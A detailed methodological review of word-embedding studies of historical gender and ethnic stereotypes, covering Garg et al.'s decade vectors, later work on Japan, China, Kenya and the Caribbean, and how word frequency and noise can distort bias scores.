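Garg and colleagues used Hispanic surnames as a control. They expected gradual change because no single event dominated the history of Hispanic immigration, and that is what they reported.

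They had already dated these shifts in a preprint of November 2017, before they added the statistical tests to the published version. The tests therefore check patterns that they had already picked out by eye. The appendix reports a p-value for each transition between neighboring decades:

| Transition | Women, SGNS | Women, SVD | Asian | Russian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s to 1920s | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
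| 1920s to 1930s | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.053 | 0.0016 |
| 1930s to 1940s | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1940s to 1950s | 0.040 | 0.0007 | 0.71 | 0.0011 | 0.71 |
| 1950s to 1960s | 0.37 | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| 1960s to 1970s | 0.00007 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| 1970s to 1980s | 0.029 | 0.00004 | 0.0007 | 0.040 | 0.45 |
| 1980s to 1990s | 0.45 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.0016 | 1.00 |

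With SGNS vectors, the women's series supports the article. Its lowest p-value by far is for the change between the 1960s and 1970s, which Garg and colleagues report as the largest between neighboring decades.

With SVD vectors trained on the same text, the main change comes a decade later. Between the 1970s and 1980s, the correlations with other decades move by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.05 between the 1960s and 1970s. The occupation scores also change most, on average, between the 1960s and 1970s with SGNS, though only narrowly, and between the 1970s and 1980s with SVD. There is no strong reason to prefer the SGNS date, since SVD did better at detecting known changes of meaning in a corpus of this size, and its adjective scores agreed slightly better with the surveys of 1977 and 1990.

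Six of the eight SVD transitions for women are significant, but the test flags unusually small changes as well as large ones. In three of the six (1910s to 1920s, 1940s to 1950s, and 1950s to 1960s), hardly any correlation moves by more than 0.01.

Both methods agree that the adjectives kept much the same gender associations for half a century and then changed considerably at some point between the 1960s and the 1980s. In the SVD vectors, the associations in any two decades from the 1910s to the 1960s correlate at 0.93 or more, while those in the 1990s correlate with those decades at only 0.75 to 0.84.

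Sommerauer and Fokkens (2019), in *Conceptual Change and Distributional Semantic Models*, found similar disagreements with the same family of decade vectors. They tested whether language about race shifted from biology towards culture over the twentieth century, as social scientists believe. In the Google Books vectors, *cultural* and *inferior* moved apart under SGNS and SVD but closer together in the uncompressed table of word associations. A standard analysis seemed to confirm five of their hypotheses, but only two held up under other methods. In COHA, the relationship between *races* and *immigrants* seemed to change, but the unrelated control word *nurse* followed nearly the same path. They warn that it is tempting to trust a method when it gives an expected or easily explained result, which applies well to the 2018 study.

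The dates in the other series only partly match the historical events. The first break in the Asian series falls between the 1950s and 1960s, but the immigration act became law in October 1965. More than half of the 1960s text predates it, so its effects should appear mainly between the 1960s and 1970s, where the test finds no significant break (p = 0.30). The Russian series has breaks between the 1940s and 1950s and between the 1980s and 1990s, which match the start and end of the Cold War. The supposed shift around the Russian Revolution is not significant (p = 0.71) and has the smallest test statistic in the series.

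The control also fails. The Hispanic series has a break between the 1920s and 1930s with the same test statistic (0.714) as the Russian break at the end of the Cold War. If the Russian result reflects history, the Hispanic one should too, but Garg and colleagues suggest no event that could explain it. Noise is a more likely explanation, because the 1920s scores correlate with those of the 1990s at only 0.39, while the 1910s scores correlate at 0.49. An unusually noisy embedding for the 1920s would explain that dip, but a lasting change around 1930 would not.

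### Why the p-values are too small

One noisy embedding can create a significant break because the entries in a correlation table are not independent. Each of the nine decades appears in eight of the 36 correlations, so noise in one decade's embedding can distort all eight. The break test counts these related errors as separate evidence.

Geneticists have the same problem when they compare tables of distances between people. *Identification of genes associated with complex traits by testing the genetic dissimilarity* describes a common solution, the Mantel test. It shuffles whole rows and columns together many times, recalculates the result each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real data. Shuffling decades would not fully solve the problem here, because neighboring decades resemble each other even when change is gradual, so a smooth drift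 could pass for a break.

As a rough comparison, if each of the eight transitions between decades were equally likely to show the largest change, a historian who named the 1960s to 1970s in advance would have a one-in-eight chance of being right by luck. A correct guess would therefore be much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.00007.

The number of tests adds to the problem. Counting the two further tables for occupations, the appendix contains 56 tests, and 23 of them have p-values below 0.05. We would expect about three if the test worked properly and no transition differed from the rest. Every transition except the one from the 1930s to the 1940s is significant in at least one series, so a researcher with a list of major events could find a significant break near almost any of them.

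### From dates to causes

Even knowing exactly when a break happened would not show what caused it. Diplomatic relations between the United States and China resumed in 1979, which fits the second Asian break at least as well as the growth of a second generation does. The Russian list includes *maslow*, *minsky* and *rodin*. The psychologist Abraham Maslow published his best-known book in 1954, and discussions of his work on personality could have moved the Russian surnames closer to new adjectives just as the Cold War was beginning. The 1970s brought the women's movement, but also more women in paid work and more books by women, and any of these could have changed which adjectives appear near *she*.

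Garg and colleagues make a stronger causal claim in their results than in their discussion. In the results, they write that the women's movement had a "systemic and drastic effect" on how literature and culture portrayed women. In the discussion, they describe the goal of the historical part as "quantitative exploratory analysis rather than pinning down specific causal models" and say only that the movement "correlates with" the shift. The more cautious description is accurate, but later researchers have tended to repeat the stronger one. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), for example, lists the women's movement and the growth of the Asian-American population among the broader changes that the 2018 findings reflect.

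## What have later studies found about how stereotypes changed?

Garg and colleagues studied one country over nine decades. Later researchers have extended the analysis back to 1800, added dozens of groups and trained vectors on text from Japan, China, Kenya and the Caribbean. Those who study gender and work mostly report that stereotypes weakened, while those who measure the pleasantness of the words around a group mostly report little change, even where the words themselves are new.

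### Gender and work in English-language books

Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, used the Google Books vectors from HistWords for the twenty decades from the 1800s to the 1990s. For each of four subjects (career, family, science and arts), they took eight words from published Implicit Association Tests, along with eight words for each gender. A subject's score is the average cosine of its words with the men's words minus their average cosine with the women's words. Apart from the sign, this is the cosine version of the Garg score, so a change in how tightly the gender words cluster cannot affect it.

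Career and science were associated more with men, and family and arts more with women, but all four gaps narrowed. The average gap fell from 0.054 in the 1800s to 0.019 in the 1990s. The evidence is weakest for science, whose trend is no longer significant after a correction for running four tests. The list of science words includes *Einstein* and *NASA*, an agency founded in 1958, so it can hardly measure the same thing in 1850 and 1990.

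Because the Garg score can't show which gender moved, Jones and colleagues also tracked each association separately:

| Association | Change in cosine per decade | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women and career | +0.0016 | 0.0008 to 0.0023 |
| Men and career | −0.0001 | −0.0011 to 0.0010 |
| Women and family | +0.0006 | −0.0007 to 0.0019 |
| Men and family | +0.0021 | 0.0009 to 0.0033 |

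The career gap closed because women's words moved towards career words while men's words stayed where they were. The change for family came mostly from men's words moving towards family words. Jones and colleagues connect this with the "second shift", the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for women taking on paid jobs while still doing most of the housework. The results fit this only partly, because they had predicted that women would move towards career faster than men moved towards family, and the two rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.22).

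These separate trends are also less certain than the gaps. The amount of text an embedding is trained on can raise or lower its cosines overall, and Google Books has far more text for the 1990s than for the 1800s. Subtracting one cosine from another cancels this effect, but it remains in each separate cosine. The finding of "no significant change" for women and family also doesn't rule out a rise almost as fast as the one for men.

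Other work on English text mostly agrees that gender associations weakened. *Quantifying Gender Stereotypes in Japan between 1900 and 1999 with Word Embeddings* (Sakai, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reviews several examples. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found that over the twentieth century *nurse* became less strongly associated with women and *engineer* less strongly associated with men, though neither association disappeared or reversed. *Journalist* switched from a male to a female association after the early 1950s. Bhatia and Bhatia scored the traits on established psychological scales and also found a general decline, mainly for stereotypically feminine traits.

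### Japan

Sakai and colleagues used a data set from Japan's National Diet Library, which holds counts of short word sequences from more than 970,000 digitised publications. They trained one SGNS embedding for every year of the century. Their score is again the cosine version of Garg's, with 20 pairs of gender words, and a positive value means a word is closer to women.

Sakai and colleagues expected that after the American-led occupation brought in women's suffrage and new labour laws, words for work and politics would move towards women and words for the home would move away from them. The work and politics words did shift, from leaning male to leaning female by the 1970s. But the home words, which already leaned female, came to lean further that way. Sakai and colleagues conclude that writers came to see women as both homemakers and workers.

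Their own check undercuts much of this. They also computed the average score of all 74,004 words that appear in every year's embedding, whatever the words mean:

| Words | Change in score per year |
|---|---|
| Home (85 words) | +0.000128 |
| Work (551 words) | +0.000113 |
| Politics (78 words) | +0.000119 |
| Occupations (18 words) | +0.000153 |
| All words | +0.000137 |

The whole vocabulary drifted towards women slightly faster than the words for home, work or politics did, so work words moved a little towards men relative to the average word. The drift might reflect women appearing in a wider range of contexts, as Sakai and colleagues suggest, but they also found a more mundane possible explanation in how often gendered words were used. The pronoun *kare* ("he") became common early in the century, when writers imitated Western prose, and then declined. The yearly gap in frequency between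 women's and men's words correlates at 0.60 with the average score. Without the all-words baseline, the work words' movement towards women would have looked like a clear success for the method. The same baseline would be worth computing for the American decade vectors.

A revised version of the paper, *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition*, compares trends before and after 1945. Work words drifted towards men by 0.00017 a year before then and towards women by 0.00016 a year afterwards. Politics words showed a similar reversal, but the evidence of any change was weaker for home words. Sakai and colleagues argue that the shift followed the reforms immediately, because it is significant even when they start the later period in 1946. But that period runs to 1998, so a rise that began decades later would also produce a positive slope. When they start it in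 1967, the slope for work is 0.00043, nearly three times as steep, which suggests that much of the rise came late. The volume of text also drops sharply from around 1970, because copyright limits what the library could digitise.

They also compared the occupation scores with census data. Across all 18 occupations and all census years, the scores correlate with women's share of the occupation at 0.41 (0.36 in the revised version). The correlation is strongest for doctors (0.86) and dentists (0.82), but 15 of the 18 occupations show no significant correlation on their own. Each occupation has at most nine census years of data. Almost every word in the corpus drifts towards women, so any profession that women were entering will tend to show a match.

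### Kenya, the Caribbean and Wikipedia

*Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years* covers the Kenyan newspaper *Daily Nation* from 1998 to 2019. The researchers trained GloVe vectors on separate three-year blocks, so neighbouring scores share no articles, whereas Garg's windows for the *New York Times* overlap. The gender lean of leadership words followed the balance of women and men in parliament. The correlation was high, at 0.89, but it comes from only seven blocks. Domestic words remained closer to words for women than to words for men throughout.

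Old newspapers also have scanning errors. If a program reads *woman* as *wornan*, there is one fewer example of the real word, and a false word enters the vocabulary. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) studied scanned historical newspapers from the Caribbean using WEAT, which compares two lists of topic words where Garg uses one. The link between gender and the contrast of family with career grew stronger over time, the reverse of the trend in Jones's books. Manual labour was closer to women than to men, whereas in a modern news embedding it is closer to men. The paper's explanation is that newspapers seldom recognised women's intellectual and administrative work. Notices about enslaved women, who did a great deal of manual labour, may also explain the result.

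Schmahl, Tax and colleagues found that words for science and the arts shifted towards women across successive versions of Wikipedia, whereas Jones and colleagues found that arts words shifted towards men in the books they studied. Weakening gender stereotypes may well be the typical pattern in twentieth-century English-language books, but other text does not necessarily follow it.

### Changing words, steady tone

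Garg and colleagues began with lists of words they had chosen, such as adjectives for outsiders. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, let the vectors pick the words. They represented each of 14 groups (among them Black, Irish, old, fat and poor people) with a list of labels, and used the same Google Books vectors as Jones. For every decade, their procedure was as follows:

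1. Take the average cosine of each trait word with the group's labels.
2. Subtract its average cosine with the labels of a comparison group, such as White for Black or rich for poor.
3. Rank the traits and keep the top ten.
4. Average the valence of those ten, using present-day people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is, on a scale from −4 to +4.

The first two steps resemble Garg's score. The last two are new, and they throw away how strong each association is.

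On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits reappeared in the next decade's list, as did 48% of its top fifty. Yet for nine of the 14 groups, the average valence of the traits (how positive or negative they were) showed no significant trend over two centuries. For example, *lonely* topped the list for Black people in the 1800s and *untidy* was on it in the 1950s, but both are negative. The exceptions were fat, Native American, Asian and young people, whose traits became less positive, and poor people, whose traits became slightly less negative. The traits associated with fat people changed from *jolly*, *merry* and *generous* in the nineteenth century to *antisocial* and *inept* in the 1990s.

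It is tempting to read this as a society that keeps finding new insults for the same people. A good deal of the turnover is probably noise, though, and the paper's own correlations between decades suggest as much. Charlesworth and colleagues correlated each group's scores on all 400 available traits in one decade with its scores in another, and then averaged over the groups:

| Time between the two decades | Average correlation |
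|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.82 |
| 50 years | 0.76 |
| 100 years | 0.69 |
| 150 years | 0.60 |
| 190 years | 0.52 |

The correlation falls from 1 to 0.82 over ten years, but only to 0.76 over fifty. If the ten-year drop were all real change and continued at the same rate, the correlation after fifty years would be about 0.37. So most of the difference between neighbouring decades doesn't accumulate, which is how random error in each decade's vectors behaves, and the real drift is slow. At a correlation of 0.82, if the scores follow a bell curve, fewer than half of the ten highest out of 400 will still be in the top ten a decade later. The actual lists rank differences between two groups, which are noisier still.

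Associations for women and men were the most consistent over time, and those for Hispanic and Asian people the least. Charlesworth and colleagues relate this to a theory that gender and age matter in every society, whereas racial categories are arbitrary and easier to revise. But differences in word frequency alone could produce this ranking, because words such as *man* and *woman* are far more common in old books than labels for Hispanic or Asian people, and rarer words have noisier vectors.

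The steady valence is easier to believe than the changing content, because errors that swap one unpleasant trait for another barely change the average valence of ten traits. Some of the persistence also shows in single words, such as *helpless*, which was the top trait for poor people in all twenty decades.

### Seventy-two groups, then fifty-eight

*Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large language corpora* (2023), by Charlesworth and three co-authors, extended the approach to 72 groups (36 stigmatised groups and a contrast group for each) over 115 years. The study used four collections of text, including Google Books, the *New York Times* and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Because Common Crawl has no dates, it can serve only as a check on the others. Stereotypes about social categories such as race and religion changed more than those about bodies, such as weight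 and disability. In Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed Over the Last Century*, Charlesworth interprets this to mean that "society can reinvent itself and, on the surface, pretend to be changing".

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, then asked whether total stigma in a society stays constant. They took 58 stigmatised groups, from homeless people to smokers, and found each group's top ten traits in every decade from 1900 to 2000. They dropped the comparison group and ranked traits by their plain cosine similarity with each group's labels, but they improved the valence scores by adjusting them to the historical period.

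The average valence across all 58 groups hardly changed, with an estimated slope of −0.003, a slight worsening. The slope's credible interval excludes zero but lies entirely within the study's range for no meaningful change. The result held in COHA and with shorter lists of labels. For the groups with suitable data, it also held after adjustment for how common the labels were and how much their meanings had shifted.

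They propose two mechanisms to explain the flat average. In "reproducibility", a group stays equally disliked, sometimes for new reasons. A group might be associated with *lazy* in 1900 and *idle* in 2000, or with *lazy* and then *ugly*. In "replacement", dislike moves from one group to another, as when White Northerners' hostility shifted from European immigrants to the Black Americans who arrived during the Great Migration. They classify the 33 groups whose slopes are indistinguishable from zero under reproducibility, and the 25 whose slopes are distinguishable from zero under replacement.

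The second classification doesn't work, because replacement requires some groups to become less disliked while others become more disliked. In the published table, stereotypes of 25 of the 58 groups became more negative, the rest stayed level, and none became reliably more positive.

Several of the steepest declines come from labels that changed their meaning. The largest is for HIV, which scientists identified only in the 1980s, yet its traits for 1900 include *spiritual*, *ethical* and *artistic*. The declines for restaurant servers and for gay people, whose traits for 1900 include *jolly*, are also among the largest. For illnesses, many of the "traits" describe the disease rather than the people who have it. *Severe* and *progressive* are on several lists. So is *patient*, but a static vector cannot separate the adjective from the noun.

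In the lists for 2000, *spiteful* is among the top ten traits for 25 of the 58 groups, up from seven in 1900. *Bossy* is on 20 lists and *suave* on 16, although neither was on any list in 1900. The 16 groups with *suave* include homeless people, gang members, Muslims and the uneducated, and a history of prejudice cannot plausibly explain why all of them would be seen as charming. These words seem to be close to many group labels, perhaps because they are rare in books, and the score has no comparison group to correct for this. The 2022 study did subtract a comparison group, yet its 1990s lists for Black, Asian and Native American people all contain both *suave* and *egotistical*. Some of the "new words for the same negativity" are therefore likely to come from the word vectors rather than from changes in stereotypes.

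### China

Ma, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China*, tested the same kind of measure on a society that changed much more abruptly. They trained SGNS vectors on the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, from 1950 to 2019, separately for each decade and each year. Like Charlesworth and colleagues, they subtracted a comparison group, took the top ten of 465 traits and averaged those traits' present-day valence ratings. The newspaper shows how the state portrayed people, which may differ from what its readers thought.

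Some contrasts lasted through every political upheaval. Young people scored higher than the elderly in every decade, thin people higher than fat people, and ethnic minorities higher than the Han Chinese majority. The last result is the opposite of the American pattern, but it doesn't reflect pure admiration, since the typical words for minorities were *simple* and *unsophisticated*.

The valence of other groups changed sharply. For women, it was 1.70 in the 1960s, −0.57 in the 1970s and 1.05 in the 1980s. For poor people, it fell from 1.17 to −0.80 in the 1980s, after the market reforms began. For the rich, it stayed negative throughout, again unlike in English-language books. The method evidently does not produce steady valence automatically, which makes the steadiness in English-language books more informative.

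However, the individual figures can depend heavily on how the traits are chosen. When Ma and colleagues chose the top ten traits for the Han Chinese over the whole period, the traits' average valence was −0.09. When they chose ten for each decade, using the same newspaper and formula, it was between −1.01 and −1.65.

Ma and colleagues also correlated every year's associations with every other year's. Correlations between consecutive years are normally above 0.8, but they fall below 0.4 during the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976. This is a much clearer break than any in Garg's tables. It appears for all eight groups shown, so the most likely explanation is that the newspaper's language changed as a whole. They compared each group's closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words in the five years before and after an event. With the Cultural Revolution, associations became more pleasant for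 poor people and less pleasant for women and young people. The test for women has 142 degrees of freedom, too many for ten yearly scores, so they must have counted each label in each year separately. This makes the p-values too small, although the decade figures for women moved in the same direction.

### Can stereotypes fade while negativity persists?

Both can happen at once, because the two kinds of score keep different information. Here is an invented example with four traits and a group's association with each, relative to a comparison group:

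| Trait | Valence | Association in 1900 | Association in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | −2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| dull | −1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| honest | +2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| kind | +2 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Every association has shrunk to a fifth of its former size, so a score like Garg's or Jones's would show a steep decline. But the two top traits are still *lazy* and *dull*, with an average valence of −1.5 in both years, so a measure based on top-ranked traits would show no change. This would remain true until the group and its comparison became almost indistinguishable, when noise would determine which traits ranked highest.

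The scores also measure different things. Whether writers link women with careers has little to do with whether they describe women pleasantly. In Charlesworth and colleagues' table for the whole two centuries, the top traits for women have an average valence of 1.15 and those for men 1.75, both well on the positive side. Replacing *charming* with *able* on the women's list would change the stereotype a lot but barely change the valence.

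The choice of groups also affects the results. A list of stigmatised groups drawn up today will tend to leave out people whose stigma has faded, and an average over groups that are still disliked is unlikely to show much improvement. Irish people, for example, are among the 14 groups in the 2022 study but not among the 58 in Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler's.

Stereotypes have faded more in surveys than in books. In 1933, 75% of the Princeton students surveyed picked *lazy* as a trait of Black Americans and 84% picked *superstitious*. When the survey was repeated in the 2000s, the figures were 11% and 3%. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people have learned not to admit to stereotypes, while books reveal them indirectly. That may be part of the reason, but a book that condemns a stereotype also puts the group's name near the insult, as does a history of slavery or a quotation from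 an old novel. An embedding treats all of these the same as the insult itself. It therefore helps to read the sources too, as *Representation of Jews and Anti-Jewish Bias in 19th Century French Public Discourse* did by combining embeddings with close reading.

Studies have reached different conclusions even when measuring similar things. Garg and colleagues found that outsider words became less associated with Asian surnames over the twentieth century, whereas Charlesworth and colleagues found that the top traits for Asian people became less positive between 1800 and 1999. Both studies concern the tone of what writers say about Asian people, but they differ in period, corpus and labels, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which explains the disagreement.

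Measured changes in how gay people are described can depend heavily on the label studied. In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020) studied the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015. One of their measures averages the valence of the words nearest to a group's label, with no list of neutral words and no comparison group. Overall, they found that the newspaper's descriptions of LGBTQ people became more humanising. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler, by contrast, report growing negativity for gay people in books, but the books go back to a time when *gay* mostly meant cheerful, so almost any later sense would look like a decline. Even within the newspaper, the trend depended on the word. *Homosexual* came to have much more dehumanising associations than *gay*, probably in part because writers who were friendly to gay people had stopped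 using it.

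## Can the score move because words became more or less common?

A bias score can change when *she* becomes more common in print, even if writers describe women exactly as before, because a word's vector depends partly on how often the word occurs. Experiments on modern text show this effect clearly. It is unknown how much of the American trend this effect explains, because nobody seems to have tested for it in the decade embeddings.

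### How frequency gets into a vector

If the words of a corpus were shuffled into random order, any given word would be equally likely to appear near every other word. The pointwise mutual information that SGNS in effect compresses would then be about zero for every pair, so with unlimited text every word would get the same vector.

The limited size of real corpora affects rare words most. With a window of ten words on either side, a word that occurs a million times has 20 million neighbours, which are a fair sample of the whole vocabulary. A word that occurs 100 times has only 2,000 neighbours, and chance determines which ones they are. The vectors of common words therefore end up close together, while those of rare words are scattered.

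This argument is informal, but it fits what happens in practice. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained SGNS, GloVe and FastText (a relative of SGNS that builds vectors from fragments of words) on English Wikipedia, and again on the same text in random order. They sorted the words into bands by frequency and averaged the cosines of 500 random pairs for every combination of bands. The averages for the shuffled text should all be equal, but with all three methods they were high for pairs of words that each occurred about 10,000 times or more, and mostly lower for other pairs.

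The pattern held when they used distances, as Garg does, and in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. It also appears in the vectors from the real text, whose two directions of greatest variation closely follow word frequency.

### Gender bias in meaningless text

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) examined how word frequency affects a bias score. They computed the cosine version of the Garg score, with eight words for women and eight for men, for every word that occurs at least 100 times in Wikipedia, about 222,000 words. Common words leaned towards men with both SGNS and GloVe, and rare words leaned towards women with GloVe.

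Common words might have leaned male because they really did appear more often in Wikipedia passages about men. To test this, the researchers made five copies of the corpus with the words in random order, trained new vectors on each and averaged the scores. Shuffling removes any real associations between words, but the male lean remained. It grew with frequency and was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences.

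In shuffled text, the words for women and the words for men can differ only in how often they occur. *He* appears 11.8 million times in the corpus and *she* 3.5 million times. Among the other words on Garg's lists, *him* occurs more than 300 times as often as *hers*. If the vectors of common words lie close together, common words will be closer to the group whose words are more common.

Word frequency affects some of the ready-made vectors that Garg and colleagues used for recent text more than others. In the Google News vectors, only the 100 most common words shift sharply towards men, and few if any occupations are that common, so frequency probably had little effect on the comparison with the 2015 census, which used those vectors. In the GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, the male lean is large across the 3,000 or so most common words, which must include many occupations.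 Garg's scores agreed least with the census in these vectors. Frequency may be part of the reason, but it can't ruin every comparison of this kind, since other GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia have agreed with employment figures much better.

### Making *he* rarer

Shuffling destroys real associations, so it can't show how much frequency matters when they are present. An experiment in the 2023 paper comes closer to showing this. Valentini and colleagues scored words by their cosine with *she* minus their cosine with *he*. They then deleted sentences containing *he* at random until the word occurred only a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000. *She* stayed almost as common as before. The deletions changed how often *he* occurred but, apart from chance, not the kinds of sentence it occurred in, so a good measure of association should barely have moved.

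They trained new vectors on each version and scored 4,384 ordinary English words. The results depended on the training method:

| Method | Effect of making *he* rarer | Use in Garg's study |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | Common words moved towards women, and the rest hardly changed | Decade vectors, Google News |
| GloVe | Common words moved towards women, and rarer words moved towards men | *New York Times* |
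| FastText | Words of every frequency moved towards women | None |

GloVe had the worst distortion because it changed the ranking of words as well as their average. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. With FastText, the average word in every band eventually leaned towards women, so a researcher looking at a single occupation could mistake a general shift for a stereotype. Comparisons of *african* with *european* and of *rich* with *poor* gave much the same results.

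SGNS performs best, which is somewhat reassuring because Garg's main historical results use it. The experiment also changes word frequencies much more than American English ever did. Its first step alone made *he* about twelve times rarer. But the distortion in SGNS affects common words, and many occupation words are common.

### Black names on Twitter

The most damaging example is a study by van Loon and colleagues that at first looked like a success. Using 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, they compared each area's WEAT score for anti-Black bias with five other measures. To treat the areas equally, they trained one word2vec model on a mixed sample, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. This equalised the number of tweets, but not the number of Black names in them.

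Each figure in the table is a standardised regression coefficient, which without controls is the same as a correlation.

| Measure of the area | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for Black share of names in the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
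| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five relationships in the first column are statistically significant, and they remained so after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. None is significant in the last column. Three of the five had the wrong sign even in the first column. Areas where White people expressed more racial resentment had tweets that scored as *less* biased against Black people, which makes little sense if the score measures prejudice.

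Van Loon and colleagues trace this to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place common words near common words and rare words near rare ones. Twitter users seldom mention Black names in places where few Black people live, so those names end up near the rarer, more negative words, and the score mostly measures how rare the names are.

The wrong signs are stronger evidence than the regressions that the score was misleading. The Black share of the population accounts for more than half of the variation in the share of names, and it may well influence White people's attitudes too, so controlling for the names could remove some real association along with the false one. The coefficient for segregation also hardly falls from the second-to-last column to the last.

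### Two laws that were mostly noise

Research on changing word meanings had the same problem earlier. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed two laws based on their decade vectors: common words change meaning more slowly, and words with many senses change faster. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested these laws in *Outta Control* on text in which no meaning could have changed.

Researchers took five-word snippets from English fiction in Google Books, with the same number for every year from 1900 to 1999, and shuffled them between decades so that each "decade" contained the same mixture of text from the whole century. They then trained word vectors and measured how far each word appeared to move from one decade to the next. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent movement was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one.

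In a fuller statistical model, frequency accounted for 67% of the variation in word movement in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text, so a much weaker version of the law may be true. Once the model included frequency, a word's number of senses explained almost no further variation. A third proposed law, from Dubossarsky's earlier work, was that typical members of a category change more slowly. That effect also shrank a good deal.

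A short proof in the paper explains why words seem to move when nothing has changed. Let x and y be the vectors of one word, each of length 1, from two independent samples of the same text. Their average cosine distance is

average of (1 − cos(x, y)) = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + … + Var(xₙ)

where each term is the variance of one entry of the vector from sample to sample. The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the vector comes out identical every time. Rare words have noisier vectors, so they appear to move further.

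Compressing the table of word associations strengthens the link between a word's frequency and its apparent change. In 30 samples drawn from the books of a single year, the correlation between the two was −0.295 in the uncompressed table and −0.793 after singular value decomposition. Compression distorted the rows of rare words more than those of common ones.

The same noise affects the bias score of a rare word. Dubossarsky and colleagues did not study bias scores, though, and a bias score doesn't compare a word with its own past vector.

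### Could this explain the American trends?

Word frequencies changed in two ways during the twentieth century. Corpora grew, so almost every word on Garg's lists occurs more often in the later decades. The balance between the groups also changed. *Male and Female Pronoun Use in U.S. Books Reflects Women's Status, 1900–2008* (Twenge, Campbell and Gentile, 2012) counted pronouns in nearly 1.2 million American books from Google's collection. From 1900 to 1945 there were about 3.5 male pronouns for every female one. The ratio rose to 4.5 by the mid-1960s, then fell steeply after about 1968, reaching 2 in the 2000s.

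Garg's occupation scores follow a similar pattern. They leaned furthest towards men in the 1950s with SGNS vectors and in the 1960s with SVD vectors, then moved towards women. We would expect this shift from the Wikipedia experiments, because common words should be drawn less strongly to men's words as *he* becomes less frequent relative to *she*.

Several things suggest that word frequency doesn't fully explain the changes in the scores. The fall in the ratio from 4.5 to 2 is small compared with the twelvefold change in the first step of the Wikipedia experiment. Pronouns are also only four of the 20 equally weighted words on each of Garg's gender lists. And the predicted score for an evenly split occupation rose by 0.014 between the 1920s and the 1930s, although the ratio hardly moved before 1945, so something else can shift the scores by a similar amount.

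The timing can't show whether the scores moved because of word frequency or social change, because the pronoun ratio follows women's position in society. The ratio correlates at −0.67 with women's participation in the labour force and at −0.91 with their share of law degrees. Controlling for it would therefore remove part of the change that the scores are supposed to detect. With only nine decades of data, a regression could hardly separate the two effects anyway.

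Jones and colleagues found that career words moved towards women while family words moved towards men. A general pull of common words towards women would not produce both trends unless the two lists differed a lot in frequency, so these trends are easier to defend than some others.

The trends for Asian surnames are harder to defend. Outsider words and occupations moved in opposite directions, which rules out a distortion that pushed all words the same way, but a change in frequency could affect the two groups differently. Outsider words such as *venomous* and *contemptible* are rare and unpleasant, while occupations such as *teacher* and *doctor* are common. If Asian surnames became more common in American print, that alone might have moved them away from the outsider words and towards the occupations, much as Black names do on Twitter in cities where people mention them more. Nobody has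 tested this, and the historical trend may well be real.

### The reply in Garg's supplement

Garg and colleagues knew that their word counts rose over time, but the scatter of each group's word vectors stayed roughly steady. They therefore concluded that the quality of the group vectors "cannot explain the overtime trends".

Steady scatter suggests that the group vectors did not become much less noisy, but they could still have moved. If all the women's words became more common and drifted together towards the region of common words, their scatter would stay the same while their distance to every occupation changed. The check therefore addresses random error but not the systematic shift found in the Wikipedia experiments.

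In the supplement, Garg and colleagues also included each adjective's word count as a second predictor when they compared adjective scores with the stereotype ratings from 1977 and 1990. It was not significant in any of the four regressions, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.95. In three of the four, the estimated effect was tiny and leaned towards women, the opposite of the male lean in Wikipedia.

This is useful evidence that common adjectives did not lean towards men within those two decades, but it has three gaps. The regressions use raw counts, so a few very common adjectives dominate the estimate, while the experiments found effects that build up over tenfold increases in frequency. The regressions also include the frequency of the neutral words but not of the group words, whose balance is what changed. Finally, the regressions that support a trend over time, such as the one for competence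 words, include no counts.

### Shuffled baselines

Shuffling could directly measure how much changing word frequencies move the score, but the kind of shuffle matters. Dubossarsky and colleagues moved snippets of text between decades. *Time-Out* (2019) recommends a shuffled historical corpus as a routine noise test for models of meaning change. Every decade in such a corpus has the same word frequencies, so bias scores should stay flat, and any movement would show how much they vary by chance. But because this shuffle evens out the frequencies, it would miss a trend caused by changing frequencies.

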